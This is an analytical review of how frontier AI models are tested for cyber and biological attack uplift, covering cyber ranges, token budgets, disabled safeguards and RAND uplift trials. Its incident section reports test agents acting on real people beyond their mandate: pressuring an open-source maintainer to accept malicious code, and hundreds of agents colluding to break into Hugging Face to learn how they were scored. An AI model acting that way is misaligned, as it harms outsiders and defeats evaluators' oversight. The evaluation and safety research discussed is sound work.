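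Their own test shows how hard their advice is to follow. They wrote 100 prompts based on MITRE ATT&CK, each asking for help with a small technical job, worded as a working attacker might ask a chatbot. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since superseded, agreed to answer at least 90% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude were right in just over half of cases, and Gemini in a third. The paper rates the risk as moderate because the answers mainly speed up known techniques for people who already have some technical knowledge.

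None of the 100 prompts in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's test covers any of the 47 techniques they count under resource development, the 96 for gaining initial access or the 66 for moving through a network. They explain that they chose techniques for which they could write a detailed question and check the answer automatically. This is a fair reason, since how to get into a network depends on the network, but the choice leaves out the parts of an attack where infrastructure and stolen access probably matter most. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could help an attacker obtain either, and their judgement that the risk was moderate depends partly on stages they did not examine.

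Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning, even if attackers face other obstacles for now. They agree that a framework like theirs will miss things, but reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection looks stronger today than it did in 2025. Less than two years passed between Gemini solving 11 of 50 challenges and the first complete runs of Zero Energy, and an assessor who had waited for signs of criminal adoption would have had little notice. Broad capability tests are a good way to follow such progress, but they do not show which resources attackers lack.

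### Broad stages of a biological attack

In biology, more of the steps are physical, and secrecy affects nearly all of them. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, set out to write test questions that reflect this. They say existing question sets are not organized around the steps of an attack, ignore differences between attackers and omit steps that are not strictly biological. A total score can therefore mislead. A model that fails 75% of the questions is more dangerous than its score suggests if the 25% it gets right together explain how to complete one whole task.

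Their framework so far covers only bacterial threats. It has nine categories: the decision to use a biological weapon, target selection, agent selection, acquisition, production, weaponization, delivery, enhancement of the attack, and operational security (avoiding discovery). Ten biosecurity specialists helped divide these into 27 elements and 117 tasks. Acquisition, which includes people, equipment and premises, has the most tasks, at 24. The process can return to earlier steps or take different routes, so the authors avoid calling it a chain.

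The specialists labelled each task as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or a mixture. They also noted whether it applied to every attack or only some, and guessed how much a language model could contribute, from nothing to a great deal. Essential tasks where they expected little help from AI are good candidates for steps that resources hold back. These are guesses, though, meant mainly as a guide to where to spend effort.

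Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. The authors included the second group to imitate less expert attackers, since a small extremist cell and a state programme would want to know very different things. They started with 2,991 questions and kept 1,361 after removing duplicates and any that a person could easily answer without AI. They also set aside questions that apply to terrorism in general, such as how to communicate covertly, for possible use in other tests. This keeps the set focused on biology but leaves out some of the secrecy and logistics that the authors consider important.

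Turning tasks into questions also means that a test can show whether a model gives sound advice about a resource, but not whether an attacker would obtain it. For example, if the task of recruiting staff becomes a question about how to recruit them, an attacker who gets a good answer would still have to do the recruiting.

In a later paper of the same title, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the finished test on an open-source model that they do not name. Fifteen specialists rated its answers from 0 to 10. The average was 7.3 for accuracy but only 4.8 for completeness, which measures whether an answer has enough detail for someone to carry out the task. On operational security, 72% of answers reached the lower of two accuracy thresholds, compared with at least 84% in every other category. Judging by the percentages, this category probably contained only a few dozen answers, so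 the gap may be due to chance. The authors judged the model's overall biosecurity risk to be relatively low. Better models may well give fuller answers, and laboratory trials are needed to find out whether people can act on them.

As far as the authors know, neither they nor the specialists have planned a biological attack, so they had to reason from past cases and could miss a route that a determined attacker would find. Outsiders also cannot fully check the list of tasks, because the authors restrict it to vetted users in case it helps someone plan an attack.

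In the conference talk *Sandpaper Socks*, Olivia Shoemaker (2025), who worked on both papers, makes the general argument for including such tasks, telling evaluators that scientific performance is "necessary but insufficient" for measuring real-world risk. A terrorist group that has to hide from the police and reach its target might choose a less effective agent, or decide that an ordinary weapon is easier. Evaluators who consider only the science might instead assume that the group will seek the most lethal agent it can. Secrecy and logistics thus influence what a group attempts as well as whether it succeeds.

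Her company, Frontier Design, puts specialists in counterterrorism and crime on the same teams as scientists to work out these trade-offs together. It also invites science-fiction novelists, hoping to hear about threats that specialists haven't already been discussing for 30 years. The talk's title comes from a warm-up exercise in which people think of uses for sandpaper socks. Most people start with sanding the floor and think of stranger uses later.

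Shoemaker's examples are hypothetical because much of the company's work is confidential. The company also sells evaluations of the kind she recommends. The talk makes a plausible case but offers no data. Evidence of how secrecy and organization affect a real weapons programme has to come from history, which has few cases.

### Money and staff at Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo. It also ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known from any non-state group. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs its history from interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, describes the sect's resources in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan. It was willing to spend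 millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology.

This attacker appeared well equipped, with money, premises, staff and scientific training. Its biological programme still failed and, as far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. The same organization killed 13 people with a chemical weapon, so a general shortage of funds or commitment probably doesn't explain the failure.

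Tacit knowledge is part of the explanation. The head of the programme was not a microbiologist and, according to Bleek, lacked practical experience of working with bacteria. When the study came out, Danzig said that such work requires a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A group with money can hire someone who has that feel, but only if it is willing to let an outsider in.

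A lack of resources was mostly not what held Aum Shinrikyo back. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reproduces the CNAS study's main observations, several of which concern the organization itself. The leaders did most of the important work themselves, which helped keep it secret but cut the programme off from other people's skills. The sect's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund projects, but it also gave control to some people who were badly placed to make good judgements. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, similarly thought that a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent group was a poor setting for sound scientific judgement.

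Fear of the police also set the sect back a great deal, even though the police paid it remarkably little attention. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know about. It also avoided some ordinary suppliers because it feared investigators could trace the purchases. Both decisions fit Shoemaker's argument closely, and a test of scientific knowledge would not have predicted either.

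An assessor can draw only limited conclusions from this. It is one case, and a very strange one, since the sect also looked into earthquake machines. The former leaders were recalling events from about two decades earlier, and Danzig and colleagues acknowledge gaps and uncertainties. Bleek thinks that if the sect had overcome one obstacle, several others would have remained, so historians cannot say which was decisive in its failure. A model might have improved the sect's technical judgement, if its leaders had been willing to listen, but it could not have made the group less secretive or less afraid of a raid.

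Aum's failure also doesn't show that resources will always hold such groups back. Bleek attributes it as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and a more competent group might do better with less. Aum also kept trying after repeated accidents and disappointments. Danzig and colleagues warn that failures preceded or accompanied its successes, so a bottleneck that has stopped a group several times may not stop it the next time.

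## Supplying attackers' resources inside a cyber test

After identifying which resources matter, an assessor has to decide which ones to include in the test. In cybersecurity, many of the missing resources are software or computing time, which testers can supply cheaply and usually without harming anyone. Each addition changes what the score means, because it then describes the model together with whatever the testers gave it. For example, a test that gives the model a stolen password represents an attacker who already has one.

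### Tools, access and agent software

A model needs a machine to attack from. On Zero Energy, that machine ran Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard security-testing tools. Anyone can download it for free, so supplying it gives the model little that an amateur would lack.

Giving the model a position inside the target's network helps it much more. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* (2026) describes an index that the consulting firm Booz Allen published in September 2026, covering 18 models it had tried against a defended corporate network. Four of the models took full control of the network when they started with a stolen employee credential. Only Claude Mythos did so without one. A test that supplies the credential can show what an insider, or a criminal who has bought a password, might do with a model. It provides much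 less evidence about an attacker who would first have to get in.

Booz Allen at first gave the models no supporting software, because it wanted to know what each could do alone. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for Mythos. When the firm then added scaffolding, which it calls an attack harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos. The score with the harness is therefore a better guide to what an attacker could build from the model, though the score without it better reflects the model's own ability.

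This is only one example, and The Next Web does not give a second score for Sonnet 5. It also notes that Booz Allen published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. But the pattern is plausible. Mythos reached the end without supporting software, while a weaker model needed it, and real attackers can get such software. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) links attackers' falling costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. Testing a cheap model without such a framework would probably understate what these attackers can do with it.

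### Safeguards and human steering

Developers usually release their models with filters that block dangerous requests. AISI can switch these filters off because the developers treat it as a trusted testing partner. The result then shows what the model can do, which an assessor needs to know when deciding whether it requires safeguards at all. The result also applies to an attacker who has found a way around the filters, but it overstates what an ordinary user who hasn't could get from the model.

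Testing with the safeguards on doesn't establish what such a user could do either, because a refusal is evidence only about the model configuration and the way of asking that were tested. In Booz Allen's tests, one model refused a task on the grounds that it had no credentials, but a version of the same model tuned for cybersecurity carried it out.

Testers can also have a human expert help the model. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes sessions in which an expert works with a model on a hard task to find out what it takes to solve it, and can suggest different approaches between the model's steps. Of these tests, this one comes closest to simulating an attacker with experienced staff, and it can reveal that a model that fails alone needs only one hint to succeed. However, the outcome depends on the expert, and Ghanem treats it as qualitative evidence that a danger deserves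 more rigorous study. A run with hints also cannot show that the model would succeed unaided, which is what thresholds for autonomous attacks are about.

### Computing budgets

Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes as it works, are another resource. They are easy to overlook because every test includes some. Each token costs money, and testers normally limit how many a model can use. A model that reaches the limit fails even if it was close to a solution.

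McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied how much these limits matter. The team, based mostly at AISI, ran up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. Two were in cybersecurity: a collection of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, and The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million. Larger budgets improved results substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test that keeps the same small budget every year can therefore miss a growing part of what models can do.

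On Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, so the token limit the team set for single puzzles would have cut off at least half of its runs.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of at a single one. The results then show what people with little money could achieve as well as what well-resourced attackers could. An assessor whose threat model specifies an attacker's budget, as described earlier, can look up the performance at that budget.

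The models in their study's cyber tests also received confirmation when they had completed the task. In many fields this would be unrealistic, but hacking may be an exception because an attacker can often tell at once whether a break-in has worked. Wei argues in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that this is one reason cyber agents are unusually easy to improve, since each success or failure provides clear feedback for the next attempt.

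Wei's article summarizes research at Princeton, published in full as *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). The researchers asked how far an adversary could improve an agent with a small amount of computing power and no help from human experts along the way. They considered five general methods:

- running the same task several times
- allowing more steps in each attempt
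- rewriting the agent's instructions after failures
- training the model on its own successful attempts
- reorganizing how the agent plans its work and uses its tools.

Wei and colleagues set a budget of eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which cost less than $36. With that budget, an adversary could improve the agent's performance on InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, by more than 40% over the baseline. Rewriting the agent's instructions had the most potential to improve performance. They conclude that an assessment should cover the range of improvements an adversary could afford, because testing only the original agent measures a single point in that range.

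This is good evidence that even the poorest attackers on RAND's scale can afford to improve an agent, but weaker evidence of how large the improvement would be today. The agents are from 2025, and the gain was measured on puzzles, which a model can often restart from a clean state. The Princeton researchers found that the risk varied a lot depending on whether the effects of earlier actions persist, and recommended assessing the two cases separately. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that spreading a budget over several parallel attempts helped least on tasks where those effects persist. The effects do persist in a real network, where a failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

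### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI moved from puzzles to cyber ranges because puzzles left out too much of a real attack. In early 2025 Ghanem complained that most of them ran on a few connected Linux machines, with no false leads and little need to explore. They also rarely included defensive monitoring, though he would probably want to check first how well a model avoids it. He suspected that good ranges were scarce partly because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks.

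The Last Ones involved a longer attack, but on a small, weakly defended network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on it rose from 3 to 6 of 10 attempts between April and May 2026, and that the newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Because results were rising so quickly, AISI needed a harder target to tell strong models apart.

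It intended Zero Energy, with its stronger defenses and no planted way in, to be that target. AISI gave the models an objective and no plan for reaching it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results, published on 1 December:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
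| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold. The results are most relevant to the part of the threshold about new ways of attacking hardened targets given only a high-level goal. They are less relevant to the part about zero-day exploits in many real critical systems, because Zero Energy is one simulated company.

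The comparison between models is probably the most reliable result. Most of the ways the range differed from reality applied to all three models, so they are unlikely to explain why one failed every time and two succeeded every time. It is harder to say how an attacker would fare against a real company, which requires considering each difference separately.

### Which way the caveats push

Because nobody responds to alarms in the test, its result is too high for any company with a competent security team, and other experiments suggest that the effect could be large. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on several ranges with and without AI defenders. On two simulated networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when unopposed and none against the most effective defence. On a military-style range, it went from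 taking all 16 machines to none. On a corporate range, the defender slowed it to a third of its speed and reduced the number of machines it took by 45%.

These numbers do not apply directly to Zero Energy. The defenders also strengthened the machines' security, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of responding to an intrusion. Some defenders had full control of every machine, which is more than many security teams have. Attacks on the 6- and 30-machine networks stopped after an hour, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for 15 hours. Detection alone was not enough to stop an attacker. On the corporate range, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than a leading model did but made serious mistakes afterwards. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

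**An unintended starting position.** AISI meant the models to start outside the company and first break into its outward-facing machines. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services directly. This also makes the result too high as an estimate of what an outsider could do, and AISI's completed runs cannot be used to estimate how often the models would have managed the initial break-in. The mistake matters much less for an attacker who already has a foothold, such as an insider, because they would not need to break in.

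Zero Energy is small, and all its systems run on the company's own premises. Zorz reports that AISI described this as unusual today, since most organizations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. The network also has no real users and none of the neglected old systems that accumulate in a real company.

The direction of this error is unclear. A larger network would give the models more to search and more machines to get through. *RangeFactory* (2026) generated 1,148 test networks of varying depth and size and found that attack agents were much better at making a first break-in than at continuing through several machines, which suggests that the extra machines would matter. But a real company might offer easier ways in than a tidy new range, because users make mistakes and old systems have known flaws. Cloud services could help either side, and the test provides no evidence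 about them.

**The test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.** Measuring that uplift requires results from people with and without the model, but the models worked alone throughout. A novice might contribute nothing beyond starting the agent, while an expert might have been able to break in without it and would mostly save time. The results may also be too low for an attacker with skilled staff, because AISI thinks a person steering the models could have improved them.

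Zorz describes the test's goal, administrative control of one section of the network, as narrow. A real intruder would usually go on to steal or damage something, and might be caught doing it. For this reason too, the result is somewhat too high as a measure of completed attacks.

Most of these caveats lower the estimate from the perfect score when an outsider attacks a well-staffed company. Several of them don't apply to a skilled group that already has access to a poorly monitored network, and human steering or a bigger budget could make that group's attack faster or more reliable.

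### Tests on real software and hardware

Testers can also make a test more realistic by using real products as targets. They can buy or download a database, a browser or a phone and attack their own copy. Irregular does this in a test suite called FrontierCyber, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. In some challenges the model must discover a new flaw, and in others it must exploit a known one in a realistic set-up.

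Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had graded the challenges by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predictions were evidently imperfect. But the jump between the models is clear, and GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, which Irregular is disclosing to the affected companies and projects. A test range full of invented systems could not have shown this. Irregular concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

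A test can use a real product under unrealistic conditions. In one case, the model took over part of a common browser, but the test ran without a layer of protection that ordinary users have. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past that layer. Irregular says this in its report, and without that detail a reader could easily mistake the result for a complete attack on the browser.

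Results from the firm's other suites help to interpret Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra's average success on multi-stage attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same on short exercises in avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. The detection figures probably rest on a handful of tasks, since there were only 22 short exercises across three subjects. Still, the results suggest that GPT-6 Astra had become much better at breaking in but no better at hiding. If so, the absence of a security team on Zero Energy may have made the model look considerably more capable than it was.

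FrontierCyber and Zero Energy make up for some of each other's gaps. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real products as targets, while AISI's Zero Energy range tests whether a model can combine many steps across a whole network. Neither includes a real organization with staff who might notice something odd.

### When test agents reached real people

A few of AISI's agents met such people in July 2026, though nobody had planned it. AISI had been giving agents open internet access in its cyber range tests so that they could download tools and so that the tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what happened in an exercise that compared two ranges using seven models and 122 runs.

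AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organizations on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained line of activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

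AISI had given the agents the internet connection and disabled the developers' filters, so they had not escaped from their sandbox. It had not told them to stay away from real people. It had also made mistakes in the task instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. These mistakes cannot fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

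The incident usefully complements the ranges as evidence about capability, because the agents encountered cautious people, who were absent from Zero Energy. The agents' most serious attempts failed. AISI warns against taking much comfort from these failures, because in several cases the outcome depended on someone being vigilant, and there was no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

AISI has since stopped granting internet access by default, and staff must now justify it for each test. The institute is also adding detailed controls over which systems an agent can reach, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Staff should now design evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and AISI has added checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it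 had made and the work that remained.

OpenAI had a more serious incident the same month, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which investigated independently in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was not involved.

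*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

### What offline testing gains and loses

Testing offline makes outsiders much safer. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said of AISI's incident that detecting a problem afterwards is not enough. An agent with no route to the internet cannot contact a stranger while its testers are still reading the logs.

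Offline tests can also be more accurate, because a model that looks up the answers gets a higher score without being any better at the task. Solutions to public hacking puzzles are widely available online, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve them during their experiments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find information about their own scoring. Cutting off internet access removes this source of error but also makes the test less realistic.

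Without internet access, the model loses resources that almost every attacker has. It cannot look up documentation or download a tool it turns out to need, so testers have to guess in advance what to install. This may matter less for models that can build their own tools. Other parts of the internet are harder to replace. An offline range has no real cloud services, no passwords that an unrelated company left exposed and no strangers to deceive. A model's score there provides little evidence about attacks that depend on any of these.

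Offline tests also make it harder to discover behaviour that testers don't expect. Before July, AISI had never seen an agent direct social engineering at real people, and an offline test would probably not have revealed that one would. AISI later studied similar behaviour in simulations with no live systems, but by then it knew what to look for.

Testers can choose a middle course between open access and none by allowing only the connections a task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, is written for tests of this kind, including those with safeguards disabled. It advises organizations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse each tool, permission or connection it receives. It also recommends narrow permissions, credentials that expire quickly and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying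 only on instructions to the agent or on the model's own safeguards.

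## Uplift trials in cybersecurity and their criticisms

In most of the cyber tests described so far, a model worked alone. An assessor worried about amateurs also needs to know how much better an amateur does with the model than without it. Uplift trials measure this by giving people the same tasks with and without AI.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers compare groups because one person cannot attempt the same task for the first time both with and without AI. They recruit people to stand in for the attackers in the threat model and may sort them into tiers by skill. They then randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which can use the AI model, or a control group, which cannot. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in ability, patience and everything else that affects the result. If the treatment group does better by more than chance would easily explain,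 the researchers can attribute the difference to the AI.

The researchers choose an outcome to compare, such as the share of people who finish, the time they take or the number of steps they complete. They can express uplift as a ratio, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose, or as a difference in percentage points, which can give a very different impression. For example, increases in the success rate from 2% to 20% and from 60% to 78% are both 18 percentage points, but the first makes success ten times as likely and the second only 1.3 times as likely.

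In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 such studies with people who had worked on them. All but one assigned participants at random. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

Uplift trials represent an attacker's effort and skill better than tests of a model alone, because people have to decide what to ask, judge the answers and keep going when something fails. A trial with individual volunteers still leaves out colleagues, tools from earlier attacks, stolen passwords and months of preparation. Participants in the RAND trial described next had eight hours, while even the amateur at the bottom of RAND's own scale of attackers has several days.

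### RAND's trial for AISI

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are less skilled than expert offensive researchers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on the trial, which had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI and the control group could not. The models, used as chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks covered network operations, taking control of operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and included three attack chains that participants tried to complete from start to finish.

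AI's effect on whether people completed a whole chain was generally not statistically significant in any skill tier, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

The chatbots may still have helped, because a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect, especially after the researchers divide people by skill. If half the participants were novices, for instance, each novice group would have had about 40 people, and an 18-point gap would be a difference of about seven people. On the harder chains, almost nobody in either group succeeded, so the completion rate cannot distinguish a model that helps a little from one that helps a lot but not quite enough.

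Scores for individual steps are more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. A chatbot could similarly keep a real attacker from giving up, so they advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither speedup is statistically significant, and both are hard to interpret because they exclude people who didn't finish. If AI helped some weaker participants finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, the finishers with AI are not comparable to those without it, and the true time saving could be larger than measured.

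Half of the people with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. The trial therefore tested chatbots with working safeguards, and an attacker who could get around those safeguards might have gained more.

Aguirre and colleagues call their evidence for the larger gain among novices limited, but it fits other research in which AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong performers. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a similar pattern among teams in a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges. In the contest, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, against 46% of the human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But teams registered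 as one kind or the other instead of being randomly assigned, so those that entered with an AI agent may already have been more skilled or more committed.

### The retest with AI agents

RAND then reused the same challenges with newer AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. These agents run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. The chatbot users in the first trial had to do much of this themselves.

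| | First trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with chatbots | AI agents, with minimal human oversight |
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 and earlier | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Eight hours available | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Control group | People without AI | None |
| Harder challenges | Nearly everyone failed | The agents solved all of them |

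The whole set of challenges cost less than $20 in model usage fees. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the human operators mainly stepped in when a process hung. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that technical participants, including some with a background in cybersecurity, had failed to complete. Having to install it may still deter some people, although a chatbot can help them do it.

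No novices took part in the retest, so this conclusion is an inference. The operators were researchers who knew that each challenge had a solution, and they may have been better than a beginner at noticing when an agent was stuck. A case from outside the laboratory provides some support. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an inexperienced hacker breached 14 companies while AI agents did the legwork. The hacker also left large gaps in the work, so the agents evidently had not supplied everything a professional would bring.

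During the retest, one model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues consider this a danger in itself, because an agent could exploit whatever an earlier intruder left behind on a system that its owner had not fully repaired. The reported times and costs are also slightly too low for an attack on an untouched target if they include that run.

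### Why the chatbot trial did not predict the agents

The first trial remains good evidence about people using 2025 chatbots. Interpreting the retest also depends heavily on the trial's control group, which shows how hard people find these challenges. But the trial could not predict how agents would perform. It ended in January 2026 and RAND published it at the end of May, while the retest describes AI as of April, so a reader who took the trial as reassurance about novices when it was published would already have been wrong.

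Part of the explanation is that the trial measured a person and a model together, and the person may have been the weaker of the two. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 people who had an AI assistant at a live capture-the-flag contest, and ran four autonomous agents on the same new challenges. People's prompting limited what they got from the assistant. Agents that wrote their own prompts and chose their own tools avoided this limit, beat most of the human teams and came second overall. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found something similar in biology, where the best model working alone outscored novices with AI access on most benchmarks. In such cases, an uplift trial underestimates what attackers could do if they were willing to let the model work alone.

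RAND's retest used an improved model and also changed the software around it, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The Next Web described a Booz Allen test in which adding attack software alone brought a weak model close to the strongest one, so the software could account for a good part of the change in RAND's results.

Evidence from real misuse partly complicates this contrast between chatbots and agents. Anthropic analyzed 832 account bans for malicious cyber activity where it had enough detail to study the techniques involved. It reports that the platform people used, such as an agentic coding tool or a direct connection to the model, had no bearing on how dangerous their actions were. But Anthropic judged people by the techniques they asked about, whereas RAND measured whether the attacks worked. Someone using a chatbot could ask about the same advanced technique as someone using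 an agent but fail to carry it out. Anthropic also expects the software that attackers build around a model to become the main thing that separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest.

The same analysis raises a problem for trials that group participants by skill. Anthropic found that working across every stage of an attack is no longer a sign of a highly skilled attacker. A trial that recruits "novices" and "technical participants" assumes that the difference in skill greatly affects what people can do, but this may no longer be true when they use agents that need only simple prompts.

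### Problems that practitioners report

In July and August 2025, before either RAND study, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift studies in biosecurity, cybersecurity, education, work and other fields. Several of the difficulties these people described apply directly to both RAND studies.

| Problem | Remedies that the interviewees propose |
|---|---|
| The model changes during the trial | Have providers guarantee a fixed version, label every version clearly and give researchers secure access to saved copies |
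| The baseline shifts | State which tools the AI replaces or adds to, and agree on standard sets of tools for control groups |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Measure that skill, balance the groups by experience, offer training or adjust for skill in the analysis |
| AI use leaks into the control group | Monitor participants, lend them restricted laptops, block websites, keep the groups apart and let people admit to cheating without penalty |

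Paskov and colleagues consider only one problem on their list, changing models, to be specific to language models. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a publicly available model had begun to refuse many more requests under the same name. The team could no longer use the earlier version. RAND's trial lasted several months and half of its AI users had requests refused, so an unannounced change in safeguards could have given later participants a less helpful tool than earlier ones. If such a change affects everyone in the treatment group alike, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but the result describes a changing service rather than a single model.

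Keeping the version fixed solves that problem, because the researchers know exactly which model they tested. But it also makes the results more likely to be out of date by publication, when attackers may be using a different model. Repeating the trial is harder than repeating a set of written questions, because the researchers would need to recruit new people. RAND produced a quick update only by leaving out the participants.

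A control group always has some technology, and ordinary software increasingly includes AI. RAND's control group had no AI access, which makes sense for measuring the total effect of chatbots. Someone deciding whether to release a new model might instead want to compare it with the models attackers can already use. These comparisons measure different things, so a result is easy to misread if the researchers don't say which one they chose. One interviewee called the gradual drift of baselines from one model to the next a "boiling frog" problem.

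A trial that sorts participants only by hacking skill can confuse it with skill at using AI. An interviewee from an AI company said that complete beginners with AI would probably show little uplift, but that the same people might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Whether to train participants therefore depends on which attackers the trial is meant to represent. Untrained participants resemble today's novices, but trained ones may be a better guide to novices a year or two after a model's release. Another interviewee complained that studies often fail to distinguish these groups, even though safety decisions usually depend on the later one. Agents may reduce this problem, since simple prompts were enough in RAND's retest.

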